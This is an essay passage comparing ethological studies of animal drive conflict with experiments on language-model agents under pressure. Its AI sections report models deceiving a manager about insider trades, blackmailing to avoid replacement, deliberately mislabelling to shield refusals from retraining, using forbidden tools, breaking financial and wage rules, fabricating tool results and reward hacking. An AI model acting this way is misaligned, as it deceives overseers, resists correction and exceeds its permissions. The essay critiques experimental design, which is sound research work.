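*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, describes an early pressure experiment. GPT-4 played a stock trader at a firm in trouble. Its manager demanded better results, its searches for good trades failed, and a colleague predicted a downturn. GPT-4 then received an illegal inside tip. It traded on the tip in about three-quarters of runs and usually hid the reason from its manager. It made the trade less often when the researchers reduced the pressure. However, the main result doesn't show which pressure mattered, because the full version combined the manager's demands, the failed searches and the predicted downturn.

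*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues, tested how 16 models, acting as email agents at fictional companies, responded to two kinds of pressure. In some runs, the company's new strategy conflicted with the goal in the agent's system prompt, such as serving American interests. In others, the company planned to replace the agent with a model that shared its goals. A third version combined both pressures, and a control had neither. The agents could respond with harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking documents. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs with both pressures. Either pressure alone led some models to harmful acts, which almost disappeared when there was neither.

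This is a factorial design, like the one that tested male mice at different levels of hunger with and without food. The version with only a planned replacement is the most informative. If the successor will pursue the same goal, the model doesn't need to keep running for that goal to be achieved. If the model still acts harmfully, this suggests that the prospect of being replaced affects its behavior separately from the goal, or that it is following a familiar story about machines that resist being switched off.

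It is harder to tell whether the two kinds of pressure strengthen each other, because the answer depends on the scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm occurs in 1% of runs with neither pressure, 20% with the clash alone and 30% with the planned replacement alone. Adding the increases in percentage points predicts 49% with both. Adding them in log-odds, the scale used for titration, predicts 91%. So a researcher who saw 91% and compared percentages would report a strong interaction that doesn't exist on the log-odds scale.

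The log-odds prediction also depends on the control rate, the hardest of the four rates to measure. If the true control rate were 0.1%, the prediction would be 99%, and if it were 5%, 67%. A hundred runs can't reliably distinguish 0.1% from 1%. A rate can also be low because agents neither did harm nor refused, as in most of Jaipersaud and Creager's mailbox runs, so each version needs a count of the agents that did either.

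Anthropic has since reported much better behaviour in the original blackmail tests, although some of the improvement may come from models recognising that they are being tested. The 2026 follow-up searched for new failures, and one of its experiments isolates a threat that the model is told about unusually well. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had obeyed its operator. In all 18 transcripts, the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". They then changed what the prompt said about how the labels would be used.

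Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls when it was told that a "non-compliant" label would help train such refusals away. The rate was 27.8% when the prompt gave no consequence, and 16.7% when the model was told that a "compliant" label would train the refusals away. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so the stated threat to the refusals must have caused most of the errors. When the model was allowed to decline to give a label, the 85.6% fell to 4.4%. Much of its apparent willingness to mislabel had depended on having no other option, as with the rat walled into a runway.

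### Raising the pressure in steps

Animal researchers deprive different groups for different lengths of time to see how the effect grows. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with 12 models and 979 scenarios in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Each agent had a safe tool and a forbidden one, and was told that either would complete the task. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent learned that the error was not its fault.

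Whenever the agent gave up or used all 12 of its turns, a more pressing message arrived from a sender at least as senior as the last. For example, a series about time began with a deadline more than six months away and ended with one less than an hour away. Other series concerned money, scarce resources, threats to the agent, offers of influence, or weaker oversight. There were 12 messages in all, and the run ended early if the agent used the forbidden tool. On average, models used it in 18.6% of scenarios before any message arrived and in 46.9% by the end.

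Those two figures don't compare low pressure with high pressure, because they give the agent different numbers of chances. The 18.6% covers one round of up to 12 turns, while the 46.9% covers 13 rounds. Suppose an agent has the same chance p of using the forbidden tool in every round, whatever the message. Its chance of using it at some point in 13 rounds is

1 − (1 − p)^13

If p is 5%, this comes to 49%, even though pressure has no effect. Here is the same calculation for four of the models, using each model's own starting rate:

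| Model | Rate before any message | Predicted total if pressure had no effect | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 25% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 38% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 47% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 39% | 77.8% |

GPT-4o's total is almost exactly what extra chances alone would produce. Its violations came at level 5.8 on average, near the middle of the range, as expected if every round was equally risky. Gemini 2.0 Flash did far more harm than the calculation predicts, so something about the later rounds must have affected it. The totals for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 are lower than predicted, probably because their violations were concentrated in a few scenarios and extra chances in the others added little. GPT-4o's violations could have been concentrated too, with pressure raising its total to the predicted level, but we can't tell from the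 totals.

More than 90% of GPT-4o's harmful tool calls came immediately after a new message, which Sehwag and colleagues interpret as a sign that pressure overrode its safety training. But GPT-4o had abandoned the task in about half of the rounds, and any new message would have restarted it. Sending a series of neutral messages, such as "please continue", would show how much the threats added. The forbidden tool's name also mattered. Pressure raised o4-mini's rate of using the tool from 7.8% to 15.8%, but when the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name and kept the same warning about its effects, the total rate was 59.3%.

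*EAIR* (2026) avoids the problem of extra chances by using separate runs for mild and strong pressure. Groups of agents handled customer contacts and could pay compensation, up to a cap of $40 per quarter. Violations of the cap, as the study defines them, occurred in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure, a difference that could be due to chance. The strong version changed the wording, the consequences and the number of warnings all at once. In 47 of the 48 runs that exceeded the cap, several agents made payments that were each allowed by the rules but together went over the limit. That looks more like poor coordination than agents deciding to put customers ahead of the cap.

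### When a target moves out of reach

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) is a better match for an animal experiment. Its benchmark, EconSafeBench, includes simulated jobs that last 30 periods, with memory carried over between periods. In one job, an agent manages investments and has to keep risky holdings below a limit. In another, it sets wages and has to respect a legal minimum. The researchers made the performance target harder after every ten periods, but kept it at its first level in matched control runs.

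No model broke either rule in the first ten periods, and none did so at any point in the control runs. The table gives the share of actions that broke the rule once the target had changed:

| Model | Investment limit, periods 11–20 | Investment limit, periods 21–30 | Minimum wage, periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 45% | 0% |
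| o3-mini | 100% | 93.3% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90% | 76.7% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 60% | 100% |

The control runs lasted just as long, so session length alone can't explain the violations. But hunger strengthens one side of an existing conflict, whereas these agents had no conflict until they could no longer meet the target legally. For wages, this happened only in the last ten periods, when the target fell to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. All eight models obeyed the wage rule until then. Making the target even harder after that didn't reliably increase violations. With the investment limit, the average violation rate fell from 87.5% to 84.0%, and Qwen3-Max's rate fell from 100% to 60%.

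GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the investment limit almost every time but never paid an illegal wage. They seem to give a minimum wage more weight than a limit on holdings. As with the frightened rat in the alley, the outcome also depends on what the pressure is working against, so a model shouldn't be described as simply weak or strong under pressure.

A model under pressure can also refer a decision to a person. *GAIN* (2026) gave people and models decisions in which a goal conflicted with a norm. Both could follow the norm, break it or refer the decision upwards. People followed the norm 71.8% of the time without pressure and between 42% and 52% of the time with it. GPT-5 mostly responded to pressure by referring more decisions upwards, with the share rising from 31.3% to between 54% and 72%. An experiment that counted only broken norms would miss most of this change.

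### Trading off a rule or just getting worse?

Pressure could also make a model perform worse at everything, much as two days without food weakens a mouse. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) measured both rule-following and success, which helps to tell such a general decline from a goal conflict. The paper distinguishes pressure that a prompt imposes through urgent wording from pressure that arises as resources run out or tools fail. Its main experiment combines the two by giving agents rules that block the obvious way to finish a task while stressing the task's urgency.

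Under high pressure, GPT-4o's adherence score, the average share of applicable rules it kept at each step, fell from 0.711 to 0.545. Its success rate, which counts tasks it completed by breaking rules, rose from 0.609 to 0.690. We would expect this pattern if the model was trading rule-following for success. Gemini 2.5 Pro's adherence fell further, from 0.692 to 0.468, but its success rate also fell, from 0.663 to 0.585. Gemini may have broken rules to try to succeed and still failed, or it may just have performed worse. In an earlier test by the same researchers, sessions of more than 50 steps and unreliable tools also lowered rule-following without urgent messages. Either explanation would fit that result.

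Jiang and Tang then kept the part of the agent that plans from seeing urgent messages and failed attempts. They call this pressure isolation.

| Model | Adherence under high pressure | With pressure isolation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.545 | 0.561 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.468 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.328 | 0.354 |

They conclude that perceived pressure, not the difficulty of the task, causes the violations. The table supports this only in part. Isolation, which hides the signs of pressure, recovered 0.090 of the 0.224 that Gemini had lost, but only 0.016 of GPT-4o's 0.166, or about a tenth. Most of GPT-4o's fall therefore probably came from the task, or from pressure that the isolation failed to block.

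### Hundreds of failed attempts

Repeated failure is the closest thing to deprivation in these experiments. It happens within the session, the researcher can control the amount, and a working tool can end it. It also resembles what happened to Marzocco's rats, which pressed a lever harder after a single press brought no food. Those rats had lost an expected reward, which is different from going hungry for a day. An agent whose tool stops working has both problems, because it lacks what it needs and its usual way of getting it has failed.

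In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents whose tools had failed recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs, and in 6% to 26% they confidently gave an answer they had never obtained. These fabrications were most common when a tool returned only part of the data, occurring in up to 38% of runs. When a tool denied access entirely, agents usually admitted failure. The type of fault mattered more than the model did. If failure worked like hunger, fabrication should have been most common after complete failure. Partial data gives a model material for a plausible answer, so these fabrications may come from weak checking more than from a goal that grows stronger with each failure.

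*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes a similar fallback in coding agents. It reports 155 unauthorised changes, 76 cases of deception and 60 fabrications during bug fixing, and attributes them largely to agents that had failed to find the underlying fault. The counts show that such acts accompany failure. To measure how much failure increases their rate, a researcher would also need to know how often they occur in tasks that went well.

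Researchers can also look for traces of failure inside a language model. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tracked activation vectors associated with emotion words, such as "frustrated" and "desperate". In one session, the tool the model needed to answer a simple question returned no output through 847 attempts. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, while the first dozen or so commands were failing. The "desperate" vector rose gradually and then fluctuated as the model tried increasingly unusual workarounds. Towards the end, a "sorry" vector rose while the model drafted and redrafted an apology.

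In another session, the model tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" vector rose as its attempts failed, and fell when the model settled on proving only a trivial special case. The model then went over this approach 56 times, and the vector spiked again when the model briefly doubted the approach. Near the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as the model presented a final proof, which was wrong. The vectors apparently followed how well the work seemed to be going, whether or not the task was nearer to completion.

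These traces resemble a drive more than a count of violations does, because they rise with failure and fall when a way out appears. But they come from two sessions that Anthropic chose as examples, and the model's writing may have produced some of the pattern. During the tool failure, the model wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate", and a vector associated with desperation should respond to that sentence in any document. Researchers could test this by having the model summarise another agent's record of 847 failures. If the vector's activation rose just as much, it would reflect the subject of the text more than the model's own lack of progress.

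Anthropic also reports that activation of these vectors sometimes rose before reward hacking, in which a model meets the success criterion without doing the intended task. Repeated failure could cause both, so steering is needed to test whether one causes the other.

### What happens between meals

A rat gets hungrier overnight, but a language model does not change between sessions, whether they are a minute or a month apart. The agents in EconSafeBench did carry a written record from one period to the next, but a researcher can read, edit or delete that record. Language models therefore have no equivalent of Hull's D = f(h), in which drive (D) depends on hours without food (h). The closest substitute for h would be the number of failures still in the text the model reads.

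Deprivation studies also need a drive that can be satisfied, as when a fed rat stops eating. In *BioBlue*, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can pursue goals that require stopping once they have enough. In simple text simulations, a model had to keep quantities near a target, where too much was as bad as too little, or balance several goals at once. Models often did well at first but then began increasing one quantity without limit, long before the conversation reached the maximum length they could process.

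This makes a model's persistence hard to interpret. If a rat keeps pressing for food after a full meal, either its satiation has failed or it is pressing out of habit. If a model keeps pursuing a target it has already met, the goal may still be active, or the model may be continuing the pattern of its earlier actions. A researcher should first check whether the model stops when the task is complete. If it doesn't, its persistence under pressure is little evidence of how strong the goal is.

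Long sessions can weaken a goal too. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones over long tasks. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the text. An agent that breaks a rule at step 200 may therefore be copying its recent behaviour, even though the pressure on it hasn't increased.

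Length doesn't explain every effect of pressure, though. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) compared pressured and neutral conversations in which models developed ideas over several turns. Ratings of how well the models kept to the constraints were 0.343 points lower under pressure, and adjusting for the amount of text didn't change this difference. This result and the equally long control runs in EconSafeBench are good evidence that pressure can have effects beyond making a session longer.

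### Pressure as a message

A model can learn something about what a manager wants from an urgent message, whereas a rat can't learn what an experimenter wants from the strength of an electric shock. A helpful model is supposed to take what it learns into account. In one case Jiang and Tang describe, a traveller has to reach Tokyo by 9 a.m., but a rule forbids air travel. The agent searches for trains, finds that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and books a flight as an exception. Without the urgent wording, the agent refuses after finding that no train would arrive in time. The urgency may have strengthened the agent's goal of finishing the task, or the agent may have inferred from it that the traveller would welcome an exception.

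After finding no misconduct in a simulated coffee market, *CoffeeBench* (2026) gave agents a revenue target and threatened to replace them. The same prompt told them that profit, costs and margins were irrelevant to their evaluation, and that how they reached the target was "fully your decision". Any misconduct that followed might have come from the target, the threat or the apparent permission.

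One result from Ling and colleagues counts against the idea that models simply do what they think people want. In separate, one-off cases, they asked eight models outright to exceed the investment limit, and all of them refused every time. When the models had only a return target, two of them exceeded the limit in more than 90% of cases. An outright request is the clearest statement of what someone wants, so the models' beliefs about people's wishes can't be the whole explanation. But safety training teaches models to refuse outright requests to break rules, so a model that refuses a request might still act on a hint.

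Pressure can even reduce the behaviour it is meant to encourage. In *GAIN*, a personal incentive to depart from a norm nearly doubled how often people did so, from 10.9% to 20.1%. The same incentive made models depart from the norm less often, probably because the offer of personal gain made the choice look improper. For GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss, the rate fell to between 0.6% and 4.0%. No simple measure of the amount of pressure would predict this drop.

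### Taking the pressure off

Each of these other explanations calls for a different control:

| Other explanation | Control | Result if pressure has its own effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had more chances to break the rule | Replace the pressing messages with the same number of neutral ones | Violations fall |
| The session was longer | Run an equally long session in which the tools work | Violations fall |
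| The pressure suggested that people wanted an exception | Say that the rule still applies and that an honest failure is acceptable, but leave the shortage in place | Some violations remain |
| The agent was performing worse at everything | Insert unrelated questions at the same point | Accuracy on them holds up while violations rise |
| The agent was copying its earlier violations | Remove those violations from the record | Violations continue |

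Another control is to remove the pressure midway and see whether behaviour returns to its earlier level. EconSafeBench only makes its targets harder, and PropensityBench only escalates its messages, so neither tests this. The control is easy to set up badly, though. If an agent's tool starts working again, the agent no longer needs a forbidden shortcut, and it would stop using one even if the earlier failures had left no lasting effect. Similarly, a rat stops eating when its food is removed, whether or not it is still hungry.

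Language models allow a better test because a researcher can copy a session exactly. Suppose 30 of an agent's tool calls have failed and it has not yet broken a rule. In one copy of the session, the next ten calls also fail. In the other, they succeed and the agent finishes its task. Both copies then receive the same new task, with working tools and a forbidden shortcut that would save the same amount of effort. A third agent, which has made 40 successful calls, also gets the new task.

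If the agent that is still failing takes the shortcut in 40% of runs and the other two take it in 10%, the effect of failure carries over to a new task and goes away with success, much as hunger goes away with a meal. If the relieved agent also takes the shortcut in 40% of runs, the 30 failures still in its text are affecting it despite its later success. The researcher could then delete the record of those failures and run the new task again, which no one can do with a rat's memory of a fast.

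## What do animals do when two drives are closely matched?

Titration and deprivation experiments record which option an animal takes. But when two drives are closely matched, an animal often takes neither option for a while, or does something that seems unrelated to both. This behavior can reveal a conflict that wouldn't appear in a record of choices. Head-standing in sticklebacks at a territory border is one example.

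### From hesitation to displacement

Hesitation is the simplest sign of conflict. Lorenz's jewel fish stood still with both food and young in its mouth. But stillness is easy to misread, because a rat may freeze from fear alone.

An animal may also alternate between the options. Chaffinches that find an owl fly towards it, then away, then towards it again. Miller's explanation for why his rats stopped part way down the alley probably applies here too, except that a chaffinch tends to overshoot the point where the two drives balance, in both directions.

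In a compromise posture, the animal combines parts of two actions. The parts are often intention movements, the incomplete beginnings of an act, such as a bird's crouch before it takes off. *Remarks on the Original Sources of Displays* (Moynihan, 1955) gives the example of the Aggressive Upright, a threat posture in gulls. It combines the beginnings of an advance and a peck with the beginnings of a retreat, always in much the same arrangement.

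Lorenz illustrated the idea with a three-by-three grid of drawings of a dog's face. The dog becomes more aggressive along one side, lifting its lips from its teeth, and more frightened along the other, flattening its ears. In the corner where both drives are strongest, it bares its teeth with its ears flat. If aggression and fear affect separate features, an observer could read the strength of each from a single face, and so tell a severe conflict from a mild one. To test this, someone would have to count how often dogs with each expression go on to bite or run, because drawings alone can't establish it.

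In a redirected act, the animal performs behavior prompted by one drive but aims it at a substitute target. Moynihan describes a prairie falcon that a person had disturbed at its nest. The falcon was too frightened to attack the person, but it pounced on a passing barn owl and a passing raven. Redirected acts are unusually informative because their form still shows one of the drives involved.

A displacement activity has no such obvious link. Tinbergen and his colleague Jan van Iersel described examples in sticklebacks in 1947. When two males jab head-down at a border, they make the same movement a male uses to dig a pit for his nest. Tinbergen and van Iersel regarded the jabbing as nest-digging that appears when a male can neither attack nor flee. A father normally fans his fins to drive fresh water through a nest full of eggs, but a courting male may also fan when his nest is still empty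 and something is blocking his sexual behaviour.

### Who decides that an act is irrelevant?

An act counts as displacement if an observer judges it to be out of place. Delius (1967) wrote in *Displacement Activities and Arousal* that there were no binding rules for recognising such acts. Detailed studies of a single species usually listed only two or three common displacement activities, chosen by whoever had watched the animals.

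Other observers often disagreed. Moynihan reviewed the many examples that Tinbergen had collected in 1952 and thought at most a third were really displacement. One example was a skylark singing just after it had escaped from a falcon. Many birds sing when they are hostile, and a bird that has just escaped an enemy may well be hostile, so the song may not be as out of place as it seems.

Grass-pulling in herring gulls is harder to explain. During boundary disputes, the gulls peck at the grass and tear it up. Tinbergen thought the violence was redirected attack, but he also saw displaced nest-building. Gulls build nests with vegetation, and they toss the torn grass aside with a sideways jerk of the head that they also use at the nest. Moynihan replied that a gull can direct its aggression at grass as well as at anything else, and that the jerk may just be how a gull discards something inedible.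 Both explanations involve a blocked attack, but only Tinbergen's also involves a drive to build nests.

An act classed as displacement can also turn out to be useful. Male sticklebacks sometimes break off courtship to work on the nest, and Tinbergen had classed this nest work as displacement. Ukai (1965), in *Displacement Activities in Hariyo-sticklebacks (Gasterosteus aculeatus microcephalus)*, filmed males of a Japanese form and found that they pushed the female back and returned to the nest mainly to build or repair it. They also pushed females back when the nest was missing or incomplete. A male needs a finished nest before he can mate, so the nest work was relevant to mating.

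### The overflow theory

Tinbergen and another Dutch zoologist, Adriaan Kortlandt, independently drew attention to displacement activities in 1940. They proposed that a blocked drive builds up energy that must be released some other way. In their account, when a stickleback can neither fight nor flee, the energy "sparks over" into the machinery for some other act, such as digging. The drive to fight then powers the digging, rather than a drive to build.

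The overflow theory predicts that a stronger blocked drive produces more displacement. Ukai tested this with pairs of male sticklebacks on opposite sides of a transparent partition. In the version meant to produce the strongest drive to fight, a screen hid the males from each other until both had finished their nests. Once they could see each other, they threatened often but dug very little. The theory predicts a lot of digging in this case, but Ukai assumed that owning a nest strengthens the drive to fight, and the threats are the only evidence that it did.

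The overflow theory also has a logical problem. Bindra (1959), in *An interpretation of the "displacement phenomenon"*, points out that a living animal prevented from doing one thing has to do something else. Saying afterward that overflowing energy caused the next act only redescribes the sequence. The theory needs to predict which act will appear and when.

### Two drives that cancel out

Van Iersel and Angela Bol offered a different explanation in 1958, based on terns that preened while they were nesting. They called it disinhibition, meaning the removal of something that holds an act back. It works like this:

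1. A tern nearly always has some reason to preen, such as a feather out of place.
2. It usually doesn't preen while it is brooding intensely or fleeing, because a strong drive suppresses weaker ones.
3. If an intruder frightens a brooding tern, the drives to brood and to escape also suppress each other.
4. When the two are about equal, neither has enough strength left over to suppress preening.
5. The tern preens for the ordinary reason that its feathers need attention.

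No energy passes from one drive to another in this account. Suppose, in a simplified version, that brooding has strength B and escape has strength E, and that each cancels an equal amount of the other. The strength left over is the difference between them, |B − E|. If the reasons to preen have strength P, the bird preens whenever

|B − E| < P

With P set at 2, and invented values for the two drives, the formula gives these results:

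| Drive to brood | Drive to escape | Strength left over | What the tern does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 7 | broods |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | preens |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | preens |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | flees |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | preens |

So preening should be most likely when the drives are balanced, and rarer as either becomes stronger than the other. Van Iersel and Bol found that terns preened when the conflicting drives were close to a certain ratio, for example when one parent took over the nest from the other or something alarmed a sitting bird. Rain increased preening in every situation they examined, whether or not there was a conflict. If energy from the blocked drives were the whole cause, wet feathers should have made no difference.

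The last row of the table shows a weakness in this simple version of the theory. It predicts that a bird with two weak drives will preen as readily as one with two strong drives, but terns generally preened more often and more intensely when both drives were strong. Van Iersel and Bol suggested that strong drives tend to be more nearly equal. That would explain the difference, but a later critic called some of their assumptions arbitrary, and the overflow theory predicts the same result without them.

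In 1961, Piet Sevenster used disinhibition to explain fanning in sticklebacks. A female provokes both aggression and courtship in a male, and Sevenster argued that the male fans when these two tendencies inhibit each other. This supposedly irrelevant fanning increased when the water in the nest contained more carbon dioxide, the same stimulus that makes a father with eggs fan harder. Preening responds to rain in a similar way.

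Beer, in *Ethology*, objects that both studies first use "inhibition" to name the fact that two responses don't occur together, and later use it to explain that fact. A researcher can avoid this circularity by measuring each tendency separately. For instance, one could count how often a male bites a rival in one test and courts a female in another, then use the two counts to predict when he will fan while both tendencies are active.

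### A wet feather or a dirty bill

C. H. F. Rowell's experiments with chaffinches, also published in 1961, pointed to a larger role for ordinary stimulation. Birds caught between approaching something and avoiding it groomed during the pauses. Wetting their plumage made them preen more, and dirtying their bills with something sticky made them wipe them more. The conflict gave the birds time to groom, and the state of their feathers and bills affected whether they preened or wiped their bills.

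Rowell's explanation is compatible with disinhibition but assumes less. A tern or a chaffinch needs only a pause long enough to perform the act, whatever caused the pause. Ukai preferred this explanation for the sticklebacks because a male that spends most of its time threatening has little time left for digging.

Rowell's result also affects how researchers should use grooming as a sign of conflict. Suppose chaffinches groom twice as much near a stuffed owl as near a block of wood. If the birds tested with the owl had wetter feathers, wetness alone may explain the difference. The two groups should be equally clean and dry, and have equally long pauses in which to groom.

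### Why so often preening, and sometimes sleep?

None of these theories fully explains why a few acts turn up so often. Bindra suggested that any obstruction raises an animal's arousal (how excited it is), and that high arousal favours acts the animal has practised often. Which act it performs then depends on the cues present. Preening and grooming are well practised, and their cues come from the animal's own body, so those cues are present wherever the animal is.

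The overflow theory predicts that a man who holds back when his boss insults him is more likely to be aggressive toward his family at home, because blocked aggression overflows. Bindra's theory predicts that he is less likely to be, because holding back is a sign that aggression isn't one of his strong habits. Bindra proposed this as a test but did not report a result.

Delius proposed a more specific theory, that conflict excites an animal, its brain counteracts the excitement, and some displacement activities, such as preening, are part of that calming reaction. Delius stimulated 202 places in the brains of gulls with a weak electric current, and 37 of them produced preening. Yawning occurred at 49% of those 37 places but only 4% of the others, and relaxation, with fluffed feathers and eyes closing from time to time, at 54% compared with 10%. A few of the 37 also produced sleep, while none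 of the others did.

A calming system that overshoots would explain why some animals fall asleep during a conflict. But the stimulation experiment doesn't show that preening in a real conflict has the same cause, because the current could have activated neighbouring circuits that normally work separately. Delius thought this unlikely, partly because unstimulated gulls also tend to preen, yawn and sleep close together in time.

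In their simplest forms, the four explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Both drives get stronger but stay balanced | The feathers get wet | One drive is blocked, with no second drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow | more displacement | no change | displacement |
| Disinhibition | no change | more preening | no clear prediction |
| Ordinary stimulation | more only if pauses get longer | more preening | displacement if the animal pauses |
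| Arousal | more displacement | more preening, if wet feathers are a cue | displacement |

The rain and wet chaffinch findings are evidence against pure overflow, and the terns that preened more in stronger conflicts are evidence against pure disinhibition. The last column matters most for using displacement as evidence of conflict, because animals also perform these acts when only one drive is blocked. Hungry hens that have learned to eat from a dispenser often pace and preen vigorously when they find it covered. The most likely explanation combines several of these causes. A blocked or balanced drive leaves room for other behaviour, arousal makes well-practised acts more likely, and the stimuli present help determine which act the animal performs.

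### Can a posture predict the next move?

If a threat posture comes from a conflict between attack and escape, it should help somewhat to predict which the animal will do. Allen Stokes tested this on blue tits at a winter feeding station in 1962. He noted features such as a raised crest or wings, and whether the bird then attacked, fled or stayed. The features helped predict what the bird did next, but they predicted escape better than attack.

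In *Blue Tit (Parus-caeruleus) Agonistic Displays*, Scott and Deag (1998) replayed video of 906 encounters between pairs of blue tits and found that attack was very rare. Fewer than 1% of the encounters became escalated fights, and another 2% involved a peck that went no further. Stokes had defined attack much more broadly. Scott and Deag also found that no features occurred together often enough to be treated only as parts of a single display.

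Because attacks are so rare, hit rates are misleading. An observer who ignored the birds' postures and always predicted "no attack" would be right about 97% of the time. A posture that multiplied the odds of attack by ten would be a very informative sign, but it would raise them only from about 0.03 to 0.31, or a 24% chance. Most predictions of attack based on that posture would therefore be wrong. Scott and Deag suggest relating postures to who wins the encounter, because attacks are too scarce and every win or loss provides data.

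Natural selection may also work against honest signals. The biologist John Maynard Smith argued that if a posture reliably meant "I am about to attack", opponents would back away from it. A bird that did not intend to attack could then gain by bluffing, and the posture would lose its value as a warning. In his model of a contest settled by display, rivals all display at the same intensity, and each gives up after a time chosen at random. Peter Caryl compared such models with ethologists' data in *Communication By Agonistic Displays* (1979). According to *The Functional Analysis of Display* (Paton, 1982), Caryl found that data once taken to show a graded series of threats were ambiguous.

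Paton looked for consistency in the displays of great skuas, large seabirds that gather in Scotland in "clubs" of non-breeding birds. If each posture expressed a particular balance of attack and escape, it should have been followed by similar behaviour in each set of observations. The behaviour was not reliably similar, and Paton rejected the idea that the postures signal different levels of intention, suggesting that the skua may have only one real threat display.

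This is good evidence that a skua's posture doesn't predict what the bird will do next, but weaker evidence that conflict doesn't cause the posture. A skua's next move depends partly on its opponent, and a skua that was ready to attack has no need to if the other bird leaves. If a posture appears only when attack and escape are exactly balanced, each should follow it about equally often, so we'd expect the posture to be a poor predictor.

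Experimenters can control the possible causes of a posture instead of inferring them from what the animal does next. In a 1968 study, Nicholas Blurton Jones presented captive great tits with stimuli that provoked attack and stimuli that provoked escape, separately and together. If a posture appears when both kinds are present and disappears when either is removed, that is evidence that it depends on both, even if it poorly predicts the bird's next move.

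Some postures may also have lost their connection with conflict during evolution. Courting male ducks make movements that look like preening. Moynihan thought their ancestors may simply have tidied feathers that courtship had ruffled, and that females came to respond to the movement. Selection could then have made it part of courtship, so that modern ducks perform it without conflict or ruffled feathers.

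### Taking turns

The obvious explanation for why an animal switches between two activities is competition, in which the animal serves whichever need is greater at the moment. David McFarland proposed an alternative called time-sharing, in which the dominant drive controls when each activity occurs. The dominant drive temporarily stops suppressing the weaker activity, which then appears through disinhibition. When that period ends, the animal returns to the dominant activity, whether or not the weaker drive has been satisfied.

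Interruptions can reveal which drive is dominant. For example, a male stickleback might have his nest at one end of a tank and his food at the other. Tending the nest is dominant and leaves him 60 seconds for a trip to feed. If a researcher traps him midway to the food for 10 seconds, he still has time left and should carry on. If he is trapped for 70 seconds, his time has run out and he should turn back to the nest. But if he is trapped on his way to the nest, he should continue there once released, however long he was held.

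Male sticklebacks in a tank like this behaved much as the theory predicts. Longer delays made them more likely to turn round, but only when they had been heading for the weaker activity. Most males put the nest first. Going without food for longer, or just seeing an empty food cup, made them more likely to put feeding first, while recently seeing another mature stickleback made them more likely to put the nest first. An experimenter could therefore change which activity was dominant by changing how hungry the fish was or what it saw.

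A later test found much less support for time-sharing. *Motivational Models of Courtship in Male Threespine Sticklebacks (Gasterosteus Aculeatus)* (Crawford and Colgan, 1989) compared three models of how 18 males alternated between courting and tending their nests: competition, time-sharing and random switching. The experiment varied the number of females and whether the nest held eggs. The results gave little support to competition. In 33 of 36 sessions, the measures of dominance either failed to support time-sharing or contradicted it, and the few apparent successes may have been artefacts of the method.

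Crawford and Colgan accepted random switching in those 33 sessions by default, without showing that the fish switched at random. Their measures may have been too insensitive to detect a timetable. But random switching is a serious possibility, because Richman's hungry and thirsty mice also seemed to switch at random. An animal that alternates may therefore have two active drives, neither of which controls when it switches.

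The same record means different things under the two accounts. Suppose a fish spends 80% of its time at the nest and 20% feeding. Under competition, this suggests that the need to feed builds up and the fish meets it in short visits. Under time-sharing, the dominant drive determines how much time is left for feeding, so the fish could get hungrier for a while without spending more time feeding.

### From a sign of conflict to the drives behind it

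Several of these signs together are good evidence that an animal has conflicting drives that are nearly balanced. A tern that half rises from its eggs, settles, looks towards an intruder and preens for a second is very unlikely to be preening only to clean its feathers. Van Iersel and Bol noticed that preening during a conflict was often brief and sometimes looked frantic. It also included more of the movements that are easiest to trigger, such as head shaking, than the long, orderly preening that follows a bath.

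An observer can't tell from preening alone which drives are in conflict. Terns preened when brooding conflicted with escape and when aggression conflicted with escape, but they also preened in the rain without any conflict. A posture or a redirected attack narrows the possibilities, but observers can still disagree, as Tinbergen and Moynihan did over the torn grass.

To find out which drives are involved, the researcher has to change them one at a time. Suppose a hungry hen preens in front of a covered food dispenser. If she stops preening after a full meal, hunger was part of the cause. The researcher can test for an opposing drive by uncovering the food while she is still hungry. If she eats at once, a single blocked drive is enough to explain the preening. If she stretches towards the food, draws back and preens again, something else is keeping her from eating, and the next step is to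 remove whatever might be frightening her.

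## Do language models show signs of conflict in what they write and do?

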